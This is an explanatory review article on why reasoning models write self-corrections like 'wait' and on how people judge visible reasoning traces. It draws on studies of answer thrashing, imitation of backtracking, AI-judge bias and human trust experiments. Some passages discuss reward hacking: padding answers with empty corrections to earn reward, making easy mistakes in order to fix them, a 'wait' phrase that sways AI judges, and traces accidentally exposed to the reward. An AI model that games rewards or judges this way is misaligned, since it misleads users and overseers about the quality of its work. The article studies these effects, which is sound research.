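Hard questions could produce both bad guesses and long traces. To check this, the researchers measured how much the models wrote before first reaching an answer, and found that it hardly varied with the size of the conflict. Most of the extra text came after the models had an answer and kept returning to it. The measure of conflict is cruder on the AIME problems because it uses the plain numerical distance between guess and answer, and a problem whose answer is 900 leaves more room for a large gap than one whose answer is 20.

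Two experiments on the 14-billion-parameter model tested whether the conflict causes the reflection. In the first, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer. The text after that point shrank by 31% to 53%, with little change in accuracy. This fits their explanation that rereading the question revives the first guess, but a model that can no longer see the question also has less to check its answer against. The second experiment avoids that problem by training the model to have a particular first guess. Wrong guesses led to more reflection and right ones to less.

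A "wait" that comes from a disagreement between the model's immediate answer and its reasoned one can easily be a false alarm. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's most common immediate answer was right for only 3% of the problems, while its reasoned answers were right 77% of the time. When the two disagree, the immediate answer is almost always wrong. On easier questions, where immediate answers are better, the same disagreement could be a useful warning.

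Anthropic has documented an extreme form of this conflict, which it calls "answer thrashing". The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, reproduces part of a training trace in which the model has to find the area of a triangle. The model repeatedly calculates the correct answer, 24, but writes 48. It flags the error each time, writes that it keeps giving 48 by accident, and at one point attributes this to a demon. Its final answer is 48, even though its last line of working gives 24.

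The training data listed the wrong answer, 48, for this problem, so the model had earned a higher reward for writing it. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and traced the final answer to a feature that promotes "48" and was already active during the problem statement. The model had apparently memorized the answer, so it wrote 48 even though its written corrections were right.

In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovers and gives the right output, though it sometimes gives up and returns an empty answer. Wrong labels can't be the only cause, since the model also thrashed over variable names in code. Anthropic doesn't expect users to encounter thrashing often, but the behavior shows that a model can correctly identify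 its error many times in a row and still make it.

### Learning to backtrack from examples

Models also learn to correct themselves by imitation. Unlike R1-Zero, R1 was first trained on written reasoning traces. Many smaller models, including the one in Dang's experiments, then learned from R1's output. A model that imitates a trace learns to write whatever is in it, including the mistakes that come before the corrections.

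Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, tested when backtracking helps. They trained small models from scratch on each of two puzzles, Sudoku and a four-number version of Countdown. One model learned from complete records of a computer search, including dead ends, and another learned only from correct solutions. At test time, the backtracking model made one long attempt, while the solution-only model used the same total amount of computation to make many separate attempts. The solution-only model passed if any attempt was right, which is reasonable for puzzles because anyone can check a solution.

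Backtracking won on Sudoku and lost on Countdown. The quality of the examples explains much of the difference:

| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles that the search program solved | 57% | 98% |
| Better model for the same computation | Solution-only | Backtracking |
| Effect of making the backtracking model larger | None | Improvement |

On Countdown, the backtracking model copied a search program's mediocre method so closely that it tended to struggle on the same puzzles as the program. The solution-only model found more efficient methods by itself. Sudoku also requires a deeper search, which favors a model that can backtrack.

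The backtracking model also wrote out steps it could have done internally. When Qin and colleagues trained a new model on search records with one step removed, it performed about as well as the solution-only model. So some of the backtracking model's visible searching was a habit it had learned from training.

The researchers then trained the Countdown backtracking model further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on puzzles it had already seen. It went on to solve nearly 70% of the test puzzles, compared with 57% for the original search program, and its searches looked less like the program's. Rewards for right answers taught the model to make better use of backtracking, whose form it had learned by imitation.

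These models had at most 144 million parameters and wrote search records rather than English, so the numbers won't carry over to commercial products, but the mechanism probably will. In the training experiment described earlier, Kang and colleagues likewise found that imitating reflective traces improved a model's first answers but didn't make it much better at correcting itself. A model that has learned from traces like the jacket example may write $50 first partly because it is copying their pattern.

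### When a cue becomes a target

Suppose a developer notices that answers with a correction are more often right and starts rewarding corrections directly. The model can get the reward by adding corrections everywhere, and corrections then no longer indicate a right answer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

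Take the earlier example of a model that is right 80% of the time and writes corrections twice as often in its right answers as in its wrong ones. Suppose that training leads it to add an empty correction to half of the answers that had none:

| | Right answers with a correction | Wrong answers with a correction | Chance that a corrected answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 15% | 89% |
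| Empty corrections in half of the rest | 65% | 57.5% | 82% |
| Corrections in every answer | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the reader learns nothing from a correction. Padding does the same to a cue that started as a warning sign, as changes of plan were in most of the math data. If the two starting rates were swapped, the same padding would raise the share of corrected answers that are right from 67% to 78%. The reader would lose almost all of a useful warning, though the answers would be no better.

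This argument holds only if the reward doesn't depend on whether the correction was needed. A judge that could verify that a model had fixed a real error would be harder to fool with a stray "wait". Even then, the model could learn to make easy mistakes in order to fix them.

### Do judges like the look of care?

Experiments support both rewards for right answers and imitation as reasons models write "wait". Rewards from judges may be another. Developers often use people or other models to score open-ended answers that a simple program can't check, and according to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, R1's training included a round of reinforcement learning on human preferences. If judges prefer text that looks reflective, such training could reward that appearance, but this is a possibility rather than a finding.

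The most relevant experiment on AI judges is in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025). Models had to choose the better of two answers, and DeepSeek's models favored whichever came second. On one set of answers, DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first. For DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, the figures were 93% and 39%.

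Wang and colleagues suspected that these judges treated the first answer as a draft and the second as the conclusion. They tested this by inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two. The phrase pushed the DeepSeek models further towards the second answer, an effect the researchers call "superficial reflection bias".

The phrase was between the two answers, not in either of them, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge prefers an answer that corrects itself. The experiment also needs a comparison with a neutral sentence in the same place, because these judges are easy to distract. R1's accuracy on the same set fell from 68% to 56% when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the better answer, in one case that "Answer A" would go hiking at the weekend.

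The bias may also be weaker where there are facts to check. Wang and colleagues tested the phrase only on human-preference datasets, but the reasoning models were much less sensitive to the order of the options on factual questions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) suggests that judges that reason before deciding are better at ignoring superficial features such as length and order. So a "wait" might sway a judge most on essays and advice, where users would also find answers hardest to check.

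### Do the words survive because they help?

The best reply to this suspicion is that training on right answers doesn't directly reward a model for looking careful, and an empty "wait" uses up space. If reflective words become more common under such training, they most likely accompany something useful. Qin's Countdown model, the retries in the Sea AI Lab experiment, and OLMo-3's improved ability to tell real errors from correct steps all support this.

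The reply holds only if the reward depends on the answer alone. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic exposed about 8% of the reasoning traces to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The content of the exposed traces could have influenced the rewards, but this doesn't show that the rewards favored signs of care. The reply also doesn't cover reasoning summaries, which often come from a different model with its own training.

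Even if checking helps, the words that announce it may not. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, prevented two small models trained on R1's output from writing "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and about thirty other words. As a control, they blocked other words that were equally common. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

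| | Nothing blocked | Reflective words blocked | Other common words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 63.7% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 38.7% | 41.5% | 39.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 21.6% | 23.4% | 20.5% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 91.2% | 89.5% | 88.4% |

Blocking the reflective words improved three of the four scores, but blocking other words also improved two of them, so part of the gain is unrelated to reflection. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse on both math sets without its reflective words, falling from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME, but it fell just as far when the researchers blocked other common words.

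The models had only 4,096 tokens per answer, which favors anything that shortens a trace. The smaller model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so it probably often ran out of tokens before answering. With a higher limit, the blocked words might have helped more.

Yu and colleagues also found that the models could still verify and revise their work without the usual words. A trace without "wait" may therefore include real checks, and a developer could remove the word from a model's vocabulary, or encourage it, without changing how much the model checks its work.

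## How do people respond when a machine corrects itself?

People generally think better of a machine that corrects its mistakes than of one that doesn't, but they think best of one that makes none. Typos are the main exception, since an agent that fixes a typo can seem more human and more helpful than one that never makes any. Most of this evidence comes from chatbots and voice assistants that corrected a wrong reply after giving it to someone, but in a reasoning trace the model usually corrects the error before it answers.

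### Compared with what?

A correction can make a machine look better or worse, depending on what people would have seen without it. In *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction*, Cuadra, Li and colleagues (2021) tested all four combinations of a voice assistant making mistakes or not and offering repairs or not. They had 101 students ask an Amazon Alexa device to give directions to a friend's house, text her, set a reminder and play relaxing music. The researchers scripted both sides of the conversation and told the students to imagine that Alexa could see their reactions.

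In two of the groups, Alexa got everything wrong. For instance, it gave directions to a business school with a similar name and played heavy metal. In one of these groups, it then said something like "You don't seem pleased, did I get that wrong?" and fixed the problem once the student explained it. In the other, it answered every objection with "Sorry, I didn't get that." Alexa got everything right in the remaining two groups, but in one of them it still kept asking what it had done wrong.

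The researchers then measured how successful, efficient and free of frustration the students felt. The table shows how far each group fell below the fourth one:

| Alexa's behavior | Shortfall (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| No mistakes, but needless questions about them | 0.9 |
| Mistakes, then repairs | 1.4 |
| Mistakes without repairs | 3.7 |

Cuadra and colleagues found that the assistant that repaired its mistakes did far better than the one that left them unrepaired, but much worse than the one that made none. They had predicted that the assistant that repaired its mistakes would do best.

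Much of that lead probably comes from students getting what they asked for rather than from Alexa admitting its mistakes. Students whose Alexa made repairs ended up with the right directions and the right music, while students in the group without repairs got none of the four things they had asked for. The experiment can't separate the two effects. With a reasoning trace, the user gets an answer whether or not the trace shows a correction.

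The needless questions are the closest thing in these studies to confirmatory reflection. They lost Alexa some goodwill and made it seem anxious. Eight of the 30 students in that group also reported afterwards that Alexa had made mistakes and repaired them. Their confusion is understandable, since Alexa had said "It seems I made a mistake", but it shows that people can take a check that fixed nothing for a real correction.

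Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, found that customer service agents can seem more human when they correct a typo, for example by following "helo" with "*help", than when they make none. Their studies involved 3,399 people in total. In one live chat with 518 participants, people rated the agent's humanness at 4.07 out of 7 when it corrected its two typos, 3.50 when it left them uncorrected and 3.45 when it made none, so typos alone made little difference.

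A correction also draws attention to the error, which people often miss otherwise. In the group with uncorrected typos, 38% of people failed a later question about which typo the agent had made, compared with 15% of those who saw the corrections. Excluding the people who failed did not change the result.

The evidence on helpfulness is more mixed. In the first live chat, the agent with corrected typos scored 4.91 for helpfulness and the one without typos 4.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a later experiment, people saw only a screenshot of the agent's greeting, and the gap was much larger (5.12 versus 4.02). Perhaps one misspelled word matters more when people have little else by which to judge the agent.

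Participants in most of these experiments didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a program, but users of a reasoning model know it is a program. Bluvstein and colleagues tested whether this matters in another experiment by telling some participants that the agent was a chatbot. A corrected typo still raised the chatbot's humanness rating from 2.53 to 3.25, but the gain was less than half that for an agent of unknown identity, and the rating remained below the midpoint of the scale.

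A typo also differs from a reasoning error. It suggests a slip of the finger, and participants didn't treat it as a sign of the agent's general competence. But someone who watches a model decide that a 20% cut and a 20% rise cancel out learns something about its arithmetic. Alexa's mistakes were more like reasoning errors, because understanding requests is its job, and the flawless version of Alexa did better.

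### Who makes the correction

If people are going to learn about an error anyway, it may matter who tells them. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had people chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a social chatbot that asked about their day and mentioned that it liked Italian food. During the chat, Drew made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After some more small talk, participants learned the truth from Drew, from a web page or from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry. They then rated Drew out of 7:

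| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that fixed the error without damaging the credibility of the chatbot, Drew, but their design can't show this. Participants rated Drew's credibility only at the end, and every group saw Drew make an error, so nobody knows how high the ratings would have been without one. Every group also saw the error corrected. If it had gone uncorrected, participants might have rated Drew highly too, because they would have had no reason to doubt the claim about spinach.

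The experiment does show that Drew came across better when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it. But admitting a mistake may have had little to do with this. The corrections were good explanations, with evidence and questions for the participant to think about, and people may have given credit to whoever provided one. Dr. Kerry, who had no mistake to admit, scored 5.29 for trustworthiness and 5.59 for expertise, similar to the Drew that corrected itself.

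The number of participants is also unclear. Sen and Lee recruited 120 people, 40 for each group, but report their main test as F(2, 99). The second number in such a test is the number of people minus the number of groups, so the analysis covered 102 people. The p-values for the correlations within each group fit this total, since they match groups of about 33, 33 and 36. Sen and Lee don't explain what happened to the other 18. The comparisons in the table have p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, so losing that many people could matter, especially if those who disliked Drew were more likely to drop out.

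All three corrections changed people's minds by about the same amount, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. So the Drew that corrected itself gained trust but was no more persuasive about spinach. Among people who saw Drew correct itself, those who had told it more about themselves changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.38), while the other two groups showed no such link. This is weak evidence from about 33 people, but a friendly chatbot's corrections may persuade people partly because it is friendly.

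A much larger experiment, on journalism, included people who never learned of the error. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a Toronto man had become an executioner for the Islamic State. A second feed contained a retraction from the CBC, someone else's tweet questioning the story, both or neither.

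The retraction worked well as a correction. Of the people who saw it, 19% still thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw the outside criticism and 63% of those who saw neither. But it also lowered trust in the CBC by 0.11 points on a four-point scale. The drop was larger among people who generally trusted the media more.

One of the researchers, Dan Gillmor, had expected the opposite. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, a News Co/Lab article about the study, he recalls predicting that corrections would make audiences "believe you less but trust you more". His co-author Brendan Nyhan argues there that news outlets should correct their errors regardless, because "you're going to take the hit anyway" if someone else points them out. In the study, outside criticism did lower trust in the CBC, by 0.06 points, but it convinced far fewer people than the correction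 did that the story was wrong. The CBC therefore lost more trust for each person the criticism convinced, although both drops in trust are small and the comparison is rough.

The "dilemma" is therefore mostly that readers trust an outlet less when they find out about an error. That loss of trust may also be appropriate, since publishing a false story is a reason to trust the outlet slightly less. A change of plan in a reasoning trace may also justify less trust, since it was a bad sign in most of the math data described earlier.

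### Apologies and repeated mistakes

Chatbots often apologize after a user points out an error, which is a weaker form of self-correction because the user found the error. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gets a reservation time wrong, cites an article that doesn't exist or suggests nursing and teaching to a girl who would prefer engineering. The user objects, and the chatbot apologizes and gives a better reply. Participants chose between pairs of apologies. Each apology was a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of the error or an expression of sympathy.

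Participants generally preferred apologies that offered an explanation, but they favored sympathetic ones for the biased career advice and had no clear preference in the case of the invented article. Because every conversation included an apology and a successful fix, the study shows which kind of apology people like best, but not whether apologizing raises trust.

The kind of error also mattered. People were more willing to trust the chatbot's next response after the wrong reservation time than after the invented article or the biased advice. By the same logic, a trace in which a model corrects its arithmetic might harm its reputation less than one in which it discloses that it made up a source.

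An explanation can also be more satisfying than it is informative. The chatbot explained the invented article by saying that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. The same explanation applies to the replacement article it then recommended, so a careful reader should have become more suspicious of the second reference.

Earlier research on robots suggests that words alone stop restoring trust if the mistakes continue. Sen and Lee cite one experiment in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust in a robot after repeated failures, and another in which trust rose above its original level when the system showed that it had actually improved. A long reasoning trace may contain a hundred or more hesitations, but these are more like apologies than demonstrated improvement, since they can't show that the model will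 do better on the next question.

Getting things right the first time may matter more for trust than correcting mistakes afterward. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), letting a language model refine its plans raised trust slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Participants trusted a conventional planning program far more than the language model, which the paper attributes to the program's plans being correct.

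### Doubt without a correction

"Wait, that's wrong" expresses doubt and then resolves it. Sun and colleagues, whose participants praised self-correction, also measured what happens when the doubt remains. Each of their 68 participants saw six factual questions with a model's answer and its reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt (such as "I'm somewhat hesitant about how I think about this question") or neither:

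| Last sentence | Trust in the answer (out of 5) | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 4.14 | 96% |
| None | 3.97 | 91% |
| Doubt | 3.75 | 84% |

The researchers added these sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, so they carried no information about the answer. Adding one sentence still changed acceptance by 12 percentage points.

This doesn't necessarily contradict what the participants said about self-correction. They praised models that find a mistake and change the answer, whereas the doubtful sentence only reported unease and left participants to deal with it. But what people say they value doesn't reliably predict how they react. Bluvstein and colleagues asked 403 people to predict how customers would respond to an agent that made and corrected typos. Those people expected customers to be much less interested in dealing with the agent, but the experiments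 showed no such harm. Sun and colleagues never varied self-correction, so the praise for it is only an opinion some participants gave in reply to an open question.

Their study also varied whether the reasoning was sound. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning, which suggests that they can catch some errors, although the answer is right in both versions of the example the paper prints. The question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model answers no. In the sound version, the model explains that Miami is in Florida. In the flawed version, it places Miami in California, then notes that the city is on the Atlantic and concludes that it isn't on the West Coast.

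Anyone who accepted that answer despite the flawed reasoning made the right decision. If the other questions followed the same pattern, the study measured only how often people accept right answers (H in the earlier notation), not how often they reject wrong ones. The doubtful sentence would then have only done harm, by leading people to reject right answers, though it might have been useful if some of the answers had been wrong.

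The flawed Miami reasoning is also very close to a self-correction. It contains a mistake and still reaches the right answer, but lacks an explicit correction. Adding "Wait, Miami is in Florida" after the mistake would have supplied one. Several participants complained about reasoning that seemed inconsistent with the answer, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) likewise observed that people using ChatGPT took contradictions in its explanations as a sign of unreliability. It is unknown whether admitting the mistake would have removed that suspicion, though admitting typos had a similar effect.

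Real traces may raise doubts too. *ReTrace* (2025) tested ways of turning a model's reasoning into diagrams, and some participants reported more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations. But most said they trusted the reasoning more once they understood it. The study had only 18 judgments for each format, and nearly all were correct, so it can't show whether the doubts were justified.

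### Why people might react this way

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these reactions, and they make different predictions about when a correction will raise trust.

One explanation is that a correction signals honesty. Several of Drew's users said this, and one wrote that checking and correcting its own statements "makes him appear more honest". An admission is good evidence of honesty when the speaker could have kept quiet and had something to lose. This explanation therefore predicts a larger gain when a machine volunteers a correction than when the user has already complained. It also gives users little reason to be impressed when a reasoning model writes "wait", since the model loses nothing by doing so and may have picked up the word from its training text.

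Another explanation is charitable attribution. People judge a failure less harshly if they attribute it to a passing cause, such as missing information, than to a lasting lack of ability. A machine that corrects itself shows that it can find and fix the problem, which makes a passing cause more plausible. People should therefore judge it more favorably than a machine that leaves a known error uncorrected, but not more favorably than one that made no error and so had nothing to excuse. Cuadra's results fit this pattern. Each new mistake should also make a passing cause harder to believe.

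Bluvstein and colleagues argue that correcting a typo makes a machine seem more human because it suggests a mind that pays attention to what it is writing and cares how it comes across. That should help where people want to feel understood, as in customer service. The researchers suggest that it might backfire where people expect machines to outperform humans, such as in looking up information.

People may also take visible thinking as a sign of effort. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), users of a chatbot that gave expert-style advice interpreted its displayed thinking time as work on a good suggestion and said they trusted it more. A correction lengthens the displayed reasoning, so it could raise trust in the same way even if it doesn't improve the answer.

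Exposure of error instead lowers trust, because a correction tells people about a mistake they might never have noticed. Trust should therefore fall when people would otherwise have seen a clean answer, as with the CBC's retraction, and fall little or not at all when they already know about the mistake. The loss should be greater if the mistake reflects on the machine's competence, which would explain why typos do no harm. It may also be smaller in a trace than in a conversation, because the user hasn't yet relied on the error. Drew's users had believed the claim about spinach for several minutes, while the $50 figure appears only in the model's working.

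These explanations can be applied to three versions of the jacket trace. Suppose that the reader doesn't know the right answer and would otherwise have seen a trace that went straight to the same result. The predictions are then roughly as follows, though nobody has tested them:

| | Changes $50 to $48 | Double-checks $48 | Changes $48 to $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Gain | Little effect | Gain |
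| Charitable attribution | Smaller loss | No effect | Smaller loss |
| Humanlikeness | Gain | Possible gain | Gain |
| Exposure of error | Loss | No effect, unless it looks like a real correction | Loss |

The first and last columns are identical, even though the first trace ends in the right answer and the last in a wrong one. All four explanations concern what readers infer about the machine from a correction, and they infer the same things whether or not the new answer is right. Any of these inferences could make readers more or less willing to accept answers in general, which is response bias. Readers would have to follow the arithmetic to become more sensitive to errors.

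People who already agree with a machine's answer may not respond to a correction at all, because they might not read the reasoning closely enough to notice it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that agreement with a model's verdict influenced people's trust more than anything else, even when the reasoning was flawed, and that people who agreed were less likely to spot the flaws.

### The missing experiment

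No published experiment appears to have added or removed backtracking in a reasoning trace while keeping the final answer the same. Palod and colleagues come closest, but they compared people who saw an entire trace with people who saw a summary or only the solution, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the corrections.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. One group could see the jacket trace as written, and another a version that goes straight to $40 and then to $48. The researchers would also need to test wrong answers, for example by comparing a trace that changes $48 to $50 with one that reaches $50 directly. Comparing how the visible correction affects acceptance of $48 and of $50 would show whether it earned trust or only attracted it.

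Removing a correction also shortens the trace, and readers may take length as a sign of effort. A third version would therefore replace the correction with a neutral passage of the same length, such as a restatement of the question. A fourth could keep the error but leave out the admission, as in the Miami example, to test whether readers respond to the "wait" or to the mistake.

A design like this makes corrections equally common in right and wrong answers, so it would show how people react to a correction but not whether that reaction helps them in practice. To test that, researchers would have to use unedited traces from a particular model, with corrections at their natural frequency, and give people enough feedback to learn how well that model's corrections indicate whether an answer is right.

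## Does seeing the reasoning help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Seeing a full reasoning trace may help people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves, but the evidence for this comes from one small study. In a much larger study, people who saw full traces did worse than people who saw only the answers, and people who saw summaries did no better. Both groups still trusted the model more.

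### Hard problems, five kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues wanted to test explanations on people who couldn't check the answers themselves. They recruited high school graduates, who would understand the vocabulary of physics, chemistry and math but probably couldn't solve problems from a competitive engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight such problems, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

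The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which the other model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

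For the integral described earlier, the two-sided explanation gives the correct derivation and then lists mistakes that could have made it wrong, such as forgetting to halve the result. Because the model had to argue both sides of every answer, readers couldn't tell whether an answer was right just from the presence of objections and had to judge how good the objections were.

The paper reports how many right answers people accepted and what share of the accepted answers were right. Because right and wrong answers were equally common, these two figures also determine how many wrong answers people accepted. The table adds sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), calculated with the formulas given earlier:

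| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary | 64.6% | 52.1% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 0.58 | −0.42 |

People who saw full traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. If the traces had just made people more willing to accept any answer, acceptance of wrong answers would have risen to about 70%. The traces therefore seem to have both earned and attracted some trust.

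The two-sided explanations raised sensitivity by nearly as much without making people more likely to accept answers overall. But even in the best conditions, people judged only about 60% of answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### "Persuasive but not informative"

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's judgment. Their own figures don't support this conclusion for traces.

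The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The paper states that traces increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but in its table false trust was 41.9% with full traces and 47.3% with the answer alone, the highest of the five conditions. A footnote attributes the high answer-only rate to participants' limited knowledge of the topics. That can't explain the difference, because random assignment should have made participants' knowledge about equal in every condition.

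False trust, like the number of correct decisions, depends on how often the model is right. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, false trust would have been 7.5% with full traces and 8.9% with the answer alone.

The paper has a point about errors, since people with full traces still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The traces didn't help them catch mistakes, and all of the improvement came from accepting more right answers. Where accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than missing a right one, as with a drug dose, the two-sided explanation looks like the better choice, because it was the only one that noticeably reduced how many wrong answers people accepted.

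However, the sample is too small to settle any of this. The paper's regressions compare every condition with the two-sided explanation, so they don't directly compare traces with the answer alone. Accuracy was about the same with traces as with two-sided explanations (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.93). It was lower with the answer alone (0.72, p = 0.032), and participants were more likely to accept wrong answers with one-sided explanations (1.73, p = 0.017). In the paper's simpler comparisons of the same groups, the 95% intervals for these last two differences include zero.

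The gain from traces is also uncertain. A rough calculation, treating every decision as independent, gives the 0.38 increase in d′ a margin of error of about ±0.52, so the true effect could be large or zero. The increase for two-sided explanations is just as uncertain.

### Feeling helped

After each decision, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time and the full traces 56.5% of the time, even though the one-sided explanations came from a model that had never solved the problem.

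The paper breaks down people's decisions by this rating, and its percentages are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts. For full traces they are:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reader found the trace helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Reader did not | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

Readers who felt that a trace had helped them accepted nearly every answer and could barely tell right ones from wrong ones, while those who didn't feel helped were much better at telling them apart. This suggests that feeling helped is a poor reason to accept an answer. It doesn't show that the feeling makes people careless, because readers rated the trace after deciding about the answer, and some may have called it unhelpful because they had already found a mistake in it.

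Participants had also rated how well they knew each problem before they saw R1's answer. This is how often they then judged the answer correctly:

| | Answer alone | Summary | Full trace | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

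Full traces were associated with better judgments when people had no answer of their own, and with worse ones when they did. A person who already has the right answer only needs to compare it with the model's, and may abandon it after reading a long argument for a different one. The top row is probably based on few decisions, since the researchers chose problems that most participants couldn't solve, so this evidence is only suggestive. But it may help explain why a larger study found that full traces did harm.

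### When people can work on the problem themselves

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people solve ten logic questions like those in the American law school admission test, with help from a chatbot. Unlike the exam problems, these questions need no special knowledge, and participants submitted their own answers instead of judging the model's. The researchers chose questions on which their two models gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong for half of the questions, so someone who always followed the chatbot would have scored 5 out of 10.

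One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a reasoning summary with each answer, and a third saw the full trace first and could then press a button to reveal the answer. Afterwards, everyone estimated their own score, with the promise of a small bonus for getting it exactly right:

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
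| Estimated score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the chatbot (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who saw full reasoning traces scored 0.54 standard deviations lower than people who saw only the answers, a medium-sized effect. The difference between summaries and answers alone was 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that both full traces and summaries would improve scores. Both raised trust, by 0.26 standard deviations for full traces and 0.30 for summaries.

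The result for summaries is the more reliable of the two because the summary and answer-only groups both used GPT-5. With nearly 190 people in each group, the data are consistent with summaries adding at most about 0.2 points to a score out of 10. Summaries raised trust without helping people reach right answers, which is what we would expect if they attracted trust without earning it. This comparison is also the closest to what people see in commercial products.

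The harm from full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its traces, so the researchers used a much smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. Those participants also had to get through the reasoning before they could see the answer. The lower scores could come from the traces, from the way gpt-oss-20b writes, or from this extra step.

People's own accounts suggest that some used the trace as a substitute for thinking. In the full-trace group, 35% described relying on the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. Only 21% said they worked out their own answer and then checked it against the model's, compared with 29% in the summary group. These differences are modest, but they fit the scores. People with full traces beat the chatbot's 5 points by only 0.46, while people with answers alone beat it by 1.18. Some participants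 also found the traces a burden, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

Participants overestimated their scores by 0.85 to 1.21 standard deviations, and people who gave higher estimates hardly did any better than people who gave lower ones (correlations of 0.07 to 0.10). Participants also rated their confidence after each question. A randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 56% to 59% of the time, and seeing a summary or full trace of the reasoning made no significant difference.

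Fernandes and colleagues looked for the source of the overconfidence. People who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting to use overestimated their scores more, and once the analysis took this into account, trust no longer predicted overestimation. The link between enjoyment and overestimation is only a correlation, and trust and enjoyment overlapped so much that they are hard to separate. Oddly, people who reported doing more to plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking were slightly more overconfident.

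### Finding the faulty step

A person reading a trace might want to do more than accept or reject the answer, and look for the place where the reasoning went wrong. In Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 50 people from university classes tried this with six formats of reasoning. The researchers started with correct solutions written by GPT-5 and planted a single error in some of them. Four of the formats show how preference and performance came apart:

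| | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan first, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

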